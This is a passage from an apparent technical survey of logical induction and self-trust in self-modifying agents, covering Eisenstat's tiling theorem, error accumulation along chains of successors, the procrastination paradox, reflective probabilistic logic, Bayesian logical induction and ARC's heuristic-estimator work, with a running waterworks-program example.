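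One way to gain speed is to protect the market against fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction works with traders limited to linear time, not only polynomial time, though the market then loses some of its good properties. A designer could also choose just $2^{20}$ traders in advance and give each a weight of $1/2^{20}$. The earlier calculation then limits each trader to $3\cdot2^{21}$ dollars on a budget of 1 dollar. If the pool includes the reinvesting traders, the designer knows before the market opens that each price they watch can make at most 38 swings.

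A market built this way is not a logical inductor, because a trader outside the pool might exploit it. It must still find prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested doing this with standard approximation methods such as gradient descent, using constant-time and linear-time traders in a limited domain. They considered how well such a market would learn logical patterns to be an empirical question that nobody had yet tested.

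## Trust over many steps

The self-trust theorems relate a predecessor's beliefs on one day to its beliefs on one later day. On day 400, the waterworks program can compare its present expectation directly with the one it will hold on day 800, so there is only one error to consider. It can't do this for actions, because the valve settings for days 401 to 800 will come from 400 separate decisions, each made by a slightly later version of the program. The program on day 400 must trust the version on day 401 to choose well and to leave later decisions to a trustworthy version on day 402, and so on, with a separate error at each step.

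### Adding up small errors

Suppose that trusting the decision on day $s$ carries an error of at most $e_s$, measured in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Over several days, the total error can be as large as the sum of these bounds. Take $e_s=1/s$, which tends to zero and is only 0.0025 on day 400. Over the $t$ days that follow day $t$, the total is

$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{2t}\frac1s\approx\ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

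however large $t$ is. By day 4,000,000 each error is ten thousand times smaller, but there are ten thousand times as many of them. If the errors shrink like $1/s^2$ instead, the total is about $1/(2t)$, which does tend to zero. The totals for a program that plans ahead from day 400 are:

| Planning horizon | Total if each error is $1/s$ | Total if each error is $1/s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.025 | 0.00006 |
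| 20 days | 0.049 | 0.00012 |
| 400 days | 0.69 | 0.0012 |
| Forever | no limit | 0.0025 |

These totals are worst cases, since overestimates on some days could cancel underestimates on others. Nothing cancels if $1/s$ is the chance that the version on day $s$ makes an irreversible mistake. If those chances are independent, the probability of getting from day $t$ to day $2t$ without a mistake is

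$$\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdots\frac{2t-1}{2t}=\frac12.$$

With chances of $1/s^2$, the probability of getting from day 400 to day 800 is 801/802, or about 0.999.

An asymptotic guarantee for each link is enough for a chain of fixed length, because the sum of a fixed number of errors tends to zero if each error does. If the chain's length grows in proportion to $t$, steadily shrinking errors must shrink faster than $1/t$ for their sum to tend to zero, and the theorems about logical inductors do not guarantee this.

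### Eisenstat's tiling theorem

Sam Eisenstat proved a theorem about chains of fixed length. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote it up and listed the obstacles to extending it. In this theorem, a logical inductor chooses an action, 0 or 1, every day. A utility function $U$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each infinite sequence of actions. At the waterworks, action 1 might open a relief valve for the day, and $U$ might score the whole future of a simulated plant. The actions determine the score, but the program cannot compute it in time, so all the uncertainty is logical.

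The utility function must be computable and *continuous*, meaning that the actions so far determine the utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as their number grows. Let $\delta(t)$ be an efficiently computable bound on how much of the utility is still undetermined on day $t$. The traders also receive the record of past actions as input. After 400 days there are $2^{400}$ possible records, and an efficient trader that wasn't given the actual record might never find the sentences about it.

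Continuity creates a difficulty. Suppose a good action on day $s$ adds $2^{-s}$ to the utility. By day 20, everything still to come is worth at most $2^{-19}$, or about two millionths. Any two plans then have almost the same expected utility, so a theorem that they become equal in the limit would be trivial. Eisenstat's theorem therefore uses a rescaled utility $V$. For action 0 on day $t$, with past actions $p$ and later actions $x$, it is

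$$V(p,0,x)=\frac{U(p,0,x)-U(p,a_t,x)+\delta(t)}{2\,\delta(t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action the program will actually take. Action 1 has a matching formula. (Appel's formula has the two utilities in the opposite order, which would rank worse actions higher.) The action the program actually takes scores 0.5. In the example, an alternative that gains an extra $2^{-20}$ on day 20 gains half of everything at stake and scores 0.75.

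Write $a$ for all the program's own future actions, whatever they turn out to be. The program takes action 0 if

$$E_t V(p,0,a)\ \ge\ E_t V(p,1,a),$$

and action 1 otherwise. This rule inserts each action into the formula for utility instead of conditioning on the event that the program takes it. Conditioning would require dividing by the probability of that event, and a particular run of 20 actions can easily have a probability of one in a million. As with the unlikely warnings in the self-trust theorem, division by such a number would magnify tiny errors.

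The main assumption concerns the difference between "whatever I do today" and the specific action the program chooses, written $\hat a_t$. Let $p'$ be the record without its last $c$ actions, and let $x$ be any replacement for those actions. The assumption is that, for every $x$,

$$E_t V(p',x,a)\approx_t E_t V(p',x,\hat a_t,a).$$

The program must come to value its unspecified choice as highly as the choice it actually makes, even in histories where its recent actions were different. There are $2^c$ such histories, and in each, some efficiently computable function must bound how slowly the two values converge.

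Now let $B$ be any algorithm that computes its action for each day in polynomial time, such as a fixed timetable for the valve. The theorem states that

$$E_t V(p,a)\ \gtrsim_t\ E_t V(p,b_t,\dots,b_{t+c},a),$$

where $b_t,\dots,b_{t+c}$ are the actions of $B$. In the limit, the program never expects to gain by letting $B$ control the valve from day $t$ to day $t+c$ before taking over again.

### The induction, one day at a time

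The proof begins with a handover that lasts only for day $t$:

1. By the main assumption, the program values "whatever I do today" about as highly as its specific choice $\hat a_t$.
2. By the action rule, it values $\hat a_t$ at least as highly as the specific action $B$ would take.
3. The program can compute what $B$ would do today, so it comes to give the same value to that specific action and to the description "what $B$ does today".

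Now suppose the result holds for a handover that ends on day $t+k$. To extend it by a day, the proof looks at the question through the eyes of the program on day $t+k+1$:

1. Expected future expectations equates today's value for the shorter handover with today's forecast of the value the later self will give it.
2. Inside that forecast, the actions $B$ has already taken become specific actions. The later self's own choice for day $t+k+1$ becomes specific too, by the main assumption. The assumption has to cover altered histories because here $B$, not the program, chose the most recent actions.
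3. By the action rule, the later self values its own choice at least as highly as the action of $B$ for that day.
4. The specific actions become descriptions again, and expected future expectations brings the comparison back to day $t$.

Adding one more day under $B$ therefore looks no better to the program than the shorter handover, because it expects its later self to prefer its own choice to $B$'s on that day. The same argument works for each further day up to day $t+c$, after which the altered history is longer than the assumption allows.

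One quantity can replace another inside a forecast only if the two will be close and the program on day $t$ expects them to be. If an efficient program can write down a bound on the gap, such as $1/t$, that tends to zero, the market can learn that the gap stays within the bound, and its forecasts of the two quantities then converge. For the actions of $B$, Appel argues that a trader could profit from a gap that closed too slowly, though he has not checked this rigorously. That argument can't be used for the program's own choice, so the main assumption has to include the bound.

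This requirement may be stronger than necessary. For any fixed tolerance, such as 0.01, the gap stays within that tolerance from some day onward, and a long enough computation confirms this for each later day. A logical inductor learns such patterns even if it isn't given the day they begin, and repeating the argument for smaller tolerances gives the same limit. Either way, the theorem gives no rate, because it doesn't bound the day $t$ by which the market has learned the pattern.

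Appel's full proof uses two approximations for the first day and seven for each extra day, so a handover with ten extra days uses 72. If each were off by 0.001 on day 400, the program could prefer $B$ by up to 0.072 units of $V$. One unit of $V$ represents $2\delta(t)$ of utility, so this is about 14% of everything still at stake.

### Swimming to an island that recedes

The proof does not extend to a handover that grows with time, where on day $t$ the program compares itself with $B$ over the next $t$ days. The number of approximations would grow polynomially instead of exponentially, because only histories that an efficient program can produce would matter. But the approximations do not converge uniformly, and each can become accurate at a different time. In Appel's example, the $t$th approximation becomes accurate only around day $2^t$, while the proof needs one more every day. On day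 1,024 it would need over a thousand, but only about ten would be accurate.

Appel compares the agent to a swimmer who could reach a distant island, but the island keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who simply kept swimming would arrive and still stay on the shore, because it doesn't trust itself to continue at each later stroke. Suppose that reaching the island is worth 1, staying ashore 0.5 and drowning 0. On day $t$ the swim takes $t$ strokes, and the swimmer sees a chance of $1/t$ at each stroke that it will give up and drown. Its chance of arriving is

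$$\left(1-\frac1t\right)^t\approx 0.37,$$

so it stays ashore every day, even though its trust in each single stroke tends to certainty. The swim becomes worthwhile only if the chance of giving up is below about $0.69/t$ per stroke, or 0.0017 on day 400.

Forgetting also shortens the chain. Suppose the program remembers only its last $d-1$ actions and describes the earlier ones as "whatever I did". After a long handover to $B$, the later self no longer remembers the start of the handover and assumes it made those choices itself. Its opinion is then about a different history from the one its predecessor asked about. With this kind of memory, the theorem covers at most about $d-1$ days, regardless of $c$.

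### Successors simple enough to simulate

The proof requires working out $B$'s actions in advance and inserting them into the utility function. This is possible for a timetable but not for a rewrite that consults the market's future prices, because the program would have to know those prices first. If $B$ reacts to its surroundings, the program may have to simulate those as well. The theorem therefore covers only successors whose actions the predecessor can work out in advance, and under the Vingean principle a predecessor cannot do this for a successor smarter than itself. Appel concedes that this approach avoids almost all of the hard parts of tiling. At the waterworks, the theorem can justify refusing a crude timetable, but not accepting a planner that searches further ahead.

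The main assumption can also fail, for example in an environment that simulates the program, gives utility 0 to the action the program will choose, and gives utility 1 to the other action. The program then values taking whichever action it chooses at 0. But it cannot predict which action that will be, so it gives each a probability of about 0.5 and values each specific action at 0.5, and the gap between these two valuations never closes.

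Even in a friendlier environment, the assumption requires good judgment about histories that never happened. A logical inductor gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so it can indefinitely misjudge actions it hasn't tried, such as installing a rewrite for the first time.

### Trust up to an infinitesimal

If errors accumulate along a chain, one remedy would be to make each error smaller than any positive number. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a probabilistic logic with this property in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, by which an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their logic contains a symbol $P$ for its own probabilities. Writing $\mathbb P$ for the probabilities it actually assigns, their *reflection principle*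 states that for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a<b$,

$$a<\mathbb P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb P\big(a<P(\text{“}\varphi\text{”})<b\big)=1.$$

If the logic gives $\varphi$ a probability between 0.74 and 0.76, it is certain that it does.

The principle cannot extend to exact values. Let $W$ be the sentence "$P$ gives this sentence a probability below 0.3". If $\mathbb P(W)$ were below 0.3, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what $W$ states, so $\mathbb P(W)$ would be 1. If it were above 0.3, $\mathbb P(W)$ would be 0 by the same reasoning. So $\mathbb P(W)$ is exactly 0.3, but the logic cannot assign probability 1 to this, since it would then assign probability 0 to $W$. It does assign probability 1 to the value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for every narrower margin. It assigns probability 0.3 to the value being below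 0.3 by an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than every positive fraction, just as a nonstandard number is larger than every ordinary whole number.

Exactness fails even when it is required only for probability 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a short proof using a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to "$\lambda$ does not have probability 1". Suppose a system gives probability 1 to everything it proves, and suppose that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the fact that it does also has probability 1. If $\lambda$ had probability 1, that fact would too, and so would the negation of $\lambda$, which is impossible. So $\lambda$ does not have probability 1. But this conclusion is equivalent to $\lambda$, so the system has proved $\lambda$ and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction.

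The 2013 logic avoids the contradiction because its description of its own probabilities is slightly inexact. It assigns $\lambda$ probability 1, but it also assigns probability 1 to the claim that $\lambda$'s probability is below 1, and to the claims that it is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on.

Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that such a $\mathbb P$ exists. For each coherent assignment of probabilities, they consider the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about it. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set, so it is right about itself. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute this assignment, so the waterworks program has nothing to run. Its errors are only infinitesimal, whereas a logical inductor is computable but has errors of unknown size on any given day. $\mathbb P$ also cannot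 assign probability 1 to the reflection principle as a general law about itself, because that would lead to a contradiction.

Reasoners based on informal arguments might also escape Löb's theorem. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments could plausibly trust itself enough to revise an estimate when it learns that there is an argument for the quantity being large, even without seeing the argument. But the paper points out that if such a program saw a proof that every set of axioms has some argument for its consistency, it would become almost sure that every set is consistent. Some sets are inconsistent, so a program with this kind of trust can rely too much on arguments it hasn't seen.

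### The button that is never pressed

Too much trust in later selves can lead an agent to put off a task forever. Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in a technical report announced in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) illustrate it with an agent that wants a button pressed at some time but does not care when. Each day the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again is fine, so the button will get pressed either way. It therefore waits, and it does the same every day after that.

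To formalize this, Fallenstein and Soares give the agent a default action, which is to press the button. It does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the same agent does next. If the agent trusts proofs in its own theory, it can prove that tomorrow's action will be at least as good as pressing, so waiting also has utility 1. By Löb's theorem, a theory that allows this much self-trust is inconsistent. An agent that uses ZFC instead lacks the self-trust this argument needs, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore call the Löbian obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

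*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two kinds of agents that trust their future selves. Those that do so because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so for no reason tend to be consistent but wrong. A theory can be consistent and still wrongly prove "I will press the button on some day". On any given day, it can verify only that the agent has not pressed the button yet, which is consistent with the agent pressing it on a day whose number is nonstandard.

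Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues has almost the same problem. A version of this result has a short proof using the reflection principle. Let $B_n$ be the sentence "I press the button on day $n$ or later", and suppose that on day $n$ the agent presses only if $\mathbb P(B_{n+1})$ is below 0.99.

1. Suppose $\mathbb P(B_n)$ were below 0.99 for some $n$.
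2. A press on day $n+1$ or later is also a press on day $n$ or later, so $\mathbb P(B_{n+1})$ would be below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the logic would be certain that $\mathbb P(B_{n+1})$ is below 0.99, and therefore certain that the agent presses on day $n$.
4. It would then be certain of $B_n$, which contradicts the first step.

So $\mathbb P(B_n)$ is at least 0.99 for every $n$, and the agent never presses. Requiring complete certainty before waiting does not help, because the same argument works with 1 in place of 0.99. The logic's errors about its own probabilities are infinitesimal, yet the agent gets utility 0 when it could have had 1.

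A logical inductor following this rule does slightly better. If it pressed on infinitely many days, every $B_n$ would be true, and a long enough computation would prove it. By the theorem that covered the simulated floods, the price of $B_{n+1}$ on day $n$ would then tend to 1, so it would eventually stay above 0.99 and the presses would stop. The agent therefore presses on at most finitely many days. After the last press, it remains at least 99% confident that it will press again, and it is wrong every day. No trader can profit from this error, because the theorem-prover never refutes the claim that a press is still to come.

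### What continuity rules out

The button problem cannot arise in Eisenstat's theorem, because the utility function there is continuous. This means that for any tolerance, such as 0.1, some fixed number of actions settles the utility to within that tolerance. The utility function "I press the button eventually" is not continuous, because after a million days of waiting the utility can still be either 0 or 1. In a comment on abramdemski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy notes that every computable utility function is continuous. A program that calculates the utility to within 0.1 has to stop after reading finitely many actions.

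An agent can have a continuous version of the goal if it cares about delay. Suppose that pressing the button on day $n$ is worth $0.99^n$. Waiting a day then loses 1% of the remaining value, and trusting tomorrow's self can't make up for that. But the agent must detect the loss. On day 400, pressing is worth 0.018 and waiting one more day loses only 0.00018, so an error of 0.001 in expected utility could hide it. If $\delta(t)$ is $0.99^t$, the loss is 0.005 after Eisenstat's rescaling. An agent with larger errors than this could still wait every day, and after 100 days it would have lost 63% of the value.

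Continuity also excludes some goals that seem reasonable. "Keep chlorine under the limit forever" is discontinuous, because even a million days without a breach do not guarantee that none will follow. A continuous substitute must give distant breaches less and less weight. With a discount of 0.01% a day, a breach 27 years from now counts about 37% as much as one today, and a breach a century from now counts less than 3% as much. Likewise, someone with a continuous utility function must value a civilization that flourishes for long enough and then dies out almost as much as one that flourishes forever.

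abramdemski, the forum name of Abram Demski, defends discontinuous preferences on the ground that a theory of rational choice should not exclude preferences that people may actually have. In his proposal, an agent assigns expected values to particular statements about the world and needs no utility function over complete histories. It can then value "I press the button eventually" by estimating how likely that is. Since nobody can tell from outside when an agent will procrastinate forever, he would leave the judgment to people, who could look at an AI system's behavior and tell it to push the button now.

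Kosoy objects that there may be no best policy when the utility function is discontinuous. If the first press on day $n$ has utility $1-1/n$, waiting one more day before pressing is always better, but never pressing has utility 0. Demski replies that one can aim for a bounded loss instead of an optimum. Kosoy also doubts that the expected values will be computable. In her example, someone picks a random computer program and presses the button when it halts. Anyone can simulate this process step by step, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

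Discounting allows an endless chain of trust between proof-based agents. Fallenstein and Soares use an infinite sequence of theories $T_1,T_2,T_3,\dots$ that prove only true statements. Each theory trusts the next one only about claims that a property holds for every whole number, where a finite computation can check the property for any given number. "The rewrite keeps chlorine under the limit on every day" has this form if the plant is computable. "The program eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite computation could show it to be false.

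A comparison of discounted utilities can also take this form. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of day $t$, with all weights adding up to a finite total, and let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the utilities on day $t$ under a proposed action and under the default, each between 0 and 1. The proposed action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all whole numbers $T$ and $T'$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_t u_t+\sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{T'}\gamma_t v_t.$$

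The second sum on the left is the most that the days after $T$ could contribute. If the weights, their total and the utilities are computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for each pair of numbers. An agent using $T_1$ can therefore approve a successor that uses $T_2$ to prove such comparisons, that successor can approve one that uses $T_3$, and so on indefinitely. Each approval is exact for the claims it covers, so no error builds up over successive approvals.

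## Reasoners whose self-trust is exact at every stage

The chain of theories passes trust along without error, but only for claims that a computation can check number by number. A logical inductor's forecasts of its own later prices cover far more claims, but the size of their error on any given day is unknown. One could remove this error by designing a reasoner whose probability today always equals the probability it expects to have tomorrow.

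### A market that forecasts its own price list

Sam Eisenstat proposed such a reasoner in unpublished work. Demski and colleagues describe it under the name *Bayesian logical induction*. It starts from a logical inductor whose daily prices $Q_n$ already obey the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", so the prices of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. The new reasoner, $P$, keeps these prices for some sentences and replaces them for the rest.

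A sentence is *small* on day $n$ if the market gives it a real price that day, and *large* otherwise. In LIA, the small sentences are those that some trader buys or sells. If the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, an efficient trader eventually has time to name only small ones. The prices of large sentences can then be anything without making the market exploitable, and Eisenstat uses this freedom.

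The large sentences that matter most describe the market itself. Let $q$ be a complete price list and $q[\varphi]$ the price it gives $\varphi$. The sentence "$Q_{401}=q$", with $q$ written out in full, means that $q$ is the market's price list on day 401. If the market prices 1,000 sentences that day, this sentence contains all 1,000 of them, so it is too long to be one of them. Eisenstat rounds each day's prices to a member of a finite set $D_n$ to keep the number of possible lists finite. The rounding must preserve the rules of probability and become finer quickly, or traders could profit from it.

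Four constraints then define $P$:

1. For a small sentence, $P_n(\varphi)$ is the market's own price, rounded.
2. Given a price list for a later day $m$, $P$ adopts the prices on that list: $P_n(\varphi\mid Q_m=q)=q[\varphi]$.
3. Given lists for several later days, it adopts the prices on the latest one.
4. The probabilities that $P$ gives to tomorrow's possible lists must balance today's prices:

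$$P_{n-1}(\varphi)=\sum_{q\in D_n}P_{n-1}(Q_n=q)\,q[\varphi].$$

The second constraint is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to a whole price list. Substituting it into the fourth gives

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi)=\sum_{q\in D_n}P_{n-1}(Q_n=q)\,P_{n-1}(\varphi\mid Q_n=q),$$

which is the classical identity, with no error term, on every day. The market still changes its prices through trading. But each change now has the form of a Bayesian update, in which the evidence is the new price list.

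Suppose that on day 400 the waterworks program prices two sentences, and that $D_{401}$ contains only two lists:

| | Today | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrite passes flood 400 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The bypass valve opens in flood 400 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

As in the spare-tank trial, only probabilities of 0.60 for list A and 0.40 for list B balance the first row. They also balance the second row, since 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.32. If list A arrives, the program conditions on it and moves to 0.90 and 0.20.

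If today's price for the bypass valve were 0.35, the second row would balance only if the two lists had equal probabilities, and no choice of probabilities would balance both rows. So today's list must be a weighted average of the lists in $D_{401}$, and $D_{401}$ must contain enough lists to make that possible. With 20 unrelated sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are about $10^{40}$ possible lists.

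This exactness comes from constraints that Eisenstat adds to the logical induction criterion, so the argument that any single day's prices can be ruined does not apply. If the prices of large sentences also change by conditioning on each new list, the daily equations chain together. Today's price then also equals the forecast for day 800, and no error builds up over the 400 steps.

### Certain that nothing will change

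Demski and colleagues point out that a reasoner can meet all four constraints by being certain that its prices will stay the same. For example, it can add to $D_{401}$ a list C that repeats today's prices, and give C probability 1. The balance holds trivially, because 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. If the price then moves to 0.90, the program has updated on an event it gave probability zero.

The program can also compromise by giving list C a probability $c$ and splitting the rest between A and B in the ratio 60 to 40. Its expected squared error for flood 400 tomorrow is then $0.15+0.06c$. With $c=0$, it expects to improve on today's 0.21. With $c=1$, it expects to learn nothing and has no reason to wait a day before deciding. The identity is exact for every value of $c$, so it does not determine how much the predecessor should value its successor's opinion.

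Certainty that prices will not change also conflicts with the program's small beliefs. The market may price the short sentence "Tomorrow's price for flood 400 will differ from today's" at 0.95, since logical inductors do change their prices and must learn this in the long run. The same program could therefore assign probability 0.95 to a change described in a short sentence and probability 0 to the same change described by written-out lists. This would not matter in ordinary logical induction, which does not require large beliefs to be coherent. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's constraints are an incomplete account of what large beliefs should be.

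The constraints also don't require the probabilities to be accurate. Suppose the rewrite does pass flood 400, but the market prices that claim at 0.02 on day 400, as the criterion allows. Probabilities for tomorrow's lists can balance around 0.02 as easily as around 0.70, so the program can agree exactly with its forecast of itself when both are wrong.

Exact deference is a mistake for some sentences, even when the forecast is good. Suppose the list for day 401 prices the sentence "on day 401, the market's price for this sentence is below 0.5" at exactly 0.5. The sentence is then false, but the second constraint still gives it a conditional probability of 0.5. This example follows from the constraint but is not in Demski and colleagues' paper. Bayesian logical induction lacks the gradual weight that protects the self-trust theorem from such sentences.

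Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that would carry knowledge from small beliefs to large ones. Martín Soto proposed one of these, *universal instantiation*, which requires a reasoner to believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is a large sentence. Suppose the program gives probability 0.95 to "no price list is ever the same two days running". It must give at least 0.95 to the instance about list C. Since it knows that C is today's list, it can give at most 0.05 to C being tomorrow's. Another condition, *real-value coherence*, requires the expected value of $A+B$ to equal the expected value of $A$ plus that of $B$. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would support a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

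They also sketch a version without rounding. It replaces the sum over lists with an integral over all possible lists, using the probability that tomorrow's list falls within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each one, and then lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. As written, the integral also goes to zero, because the probability of landing in a neighborhood shrinks with the neighborhood. Dividing that probability by the neighborhood's volume would correct this, but a reasoner certain that its prices will not change would still satisfy the equation.

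### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

Heuristic estimators face a similar problem, although they involve no market or sequence of days. A *heuristic estimator* $\mathbb G$ takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns an estimate $\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)$ based only on those arguments. No general-purpose heuristic estimator exists yet. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu ask what properties one should have.

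The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A computation showing that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Another computation showing that the second digit is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty computations, the estimate should be the true value, 78.

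The paper's guiding idea, the *principle of unpredictable errors*, is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to formalize it is *iterated estimation*. For every expression $Y$ and every $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb G\big(\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

An estimator that has seen only the arguments in $\Pi'$ should expect its estimate after seeing all of $\Pi$ to equal, on average, its present one. This is the classical identity with more arguments in place of a later date. Before the estimator sees any digit, it should expect its estimate after the first computation to be 90 on average.

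A second property, *error orthogonality*, requires that for all expressions $X$ and $Y$, and all $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb G\Big(\big(Y-\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)\big)\cdot\mathbb G(X\mid\Pi_1)\ \Big|\ \Pi_2\Big)=0.$$

The first factor is the error that remains after considering all the arguments in $\Pi$, and the second is an estimate that was already available by then. If they were correlated, we could improve the estimate of $Y$ by adding a multiple of the second factor. In the digits example, let $X$ be the first digit and let $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ contain only the computation of that digit. The remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, so knowing the first digit does not help predict it.

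Error orthogonality also excludes the perverse program that satisfies the classical identity but always ends up certain of the wrong answer. If $X$ and $Y$ are both the truth value of a claim that has probability 0.5 today, the product is 0 when the claim is true and −1 when it is false, so its expected value is −0.5 rather than 0.

However, an estimator could satisfy these properties "by fiat". It could check whether it is estimating its own output on a larger set of arguments and, if so, return its present estimate. As with the reasoner that is certain its prices will not change, the equation would then hold without any real reasoning about later estimates. The paper leaves open whether requiring the estimator to respect proofs and to add up its estimates correctly would exclude this trick. The properties are also hard to use in a search for a good estimator, because even their simplest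 consequences concern the estimator's behavior on its own code.

### Two tests of accuracy

To avoid self-reference, the paper also tries to replace the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average. Choose a distribution $\mathcal D$ of expressions. An estimator $f$ is *$X$-accurate* if

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0,$$

which means that no multiple of the predictor $X$ can be added to $f$ to reduce its mean squared error. With $X=1$, the estimator is right on average. It is *self-accurate* if the condition holds with $X=f(Y)$. Suppose $Y=2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator $3c_2$ is right on average and self-accurate, but it is not $c_1$-accurate, because it ignores $c_1$.

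Even accuracy on average, which does not ensure a small error on any one expression, proved hard to achieve. The paper's first test problem is to estimate the expected product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean zero. To get the exact answer, one takes the product of the covariances of the pairs in each possible pairing of the variables, then sums these products over all pairings. The number of pairings grows from 3 for four variables to 654,729,075 for twenty. A natural heuristic argument sums the products for only some of the pairings, and the question is how to combine two such arguments.

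Take four variables, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the contributions of the three pairings. In the paper's distribution they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. One argument computes $a+b$ and another computes $b+c$. Adding them would count $b$ twice. Linear regression gives each a weight of 2/3, for a combined estimate of

$$\tfrac23a+\tfrac43b+\tfrac23c.$$

Its mean squared error is 1/3, whereas either argument alone has an error of 1. Finding the weights required knowing that the two arguments share exactly one pairing. For large $n$, a short description can cover exponentially many pairings, and the paper proves that computing the overlap is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle. No efficient method can therefore find the exact regression weights unless #P-hard problems have efficient solutions. The paper conjectures that no other efficient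 method of combining the arguments is accurate either.

Random sampling can approximate the overlap. The bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ measures how far the arguments are from being redundant. Two huge sets of pairings that differ in only one member can make $\sigma$ exponentially small.

The second problem concerns the *permanent* of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Three simple estimates use only the row totals, only the column totals, or only the grand total. Regression combines them into an accurate estimator, but it can give impossible values. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 10 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are 0 and the grand-total estimate is about 8.2. The combined estimate is about −2.5, even though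 a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate. For a 2 × 2 matrix with three ones and a zero, this gives 1 × 1/1.125 ≈ 0.89, while the true permanent is 1. The result is never negative for a matrix with nonnegative entries, but it fails the accuracy conditions. The choice of $\mathcal D$ is also arbitrary. The paper therefore rejects accuracy as a formalization of the principle of unpredictable errors and offers no replacement.

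Another open problem is what the estimator should return when an argument includes calculations of every positive term of a sum but none of the negative ones. This matters for a predecessor that relies on arguments supplied by someone else. For example, an engineer could mislead the waterworks program by presenting only calculations that favor the rewrite.

### From self-agreement to a measured error

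The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where most of this work took place, has since adopted a different standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the group previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Its *matching sampling principle* sets one by comparing the estimator with random trials. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator may take about as long as running $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and its mean squared error must be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single trial.

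With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the estimator gets the running time of about 400 trials. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so the mean squared error must be at most 0.000625, a typical error of 0.025. Neither iterated estimation nor Bayesian logical induction provides a numerical bound like this for a fixed running time.

The estimator must work out its answer from the structure of the program it studies, with the help of a short explanation. To prevent the explanation from containing the answer, ARC fixes part of the program's input at random and requires a good estimate of the average over the rest. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every possible fixed part. The error bound is an average over these random choices, so the estimate for any one of them can be far off.

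The principle is a conjecture, but ARC has established versions of it for several random problems. The post *mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions and how many solutions a random logical formula has. The methods do less well on one type of random permanent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a method without sampling is substantially more efficient than sampling for simple, wide neural networks with random weights.

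These networks are untrained, but a successor worth installing would be trained. For trained networks, *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress, in the case of two-layer networks where training changes only the second layer. The matching sampling principle also places no condition on an estimator's predictions of its own output, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be poor at forecasting its later estimates.

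### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

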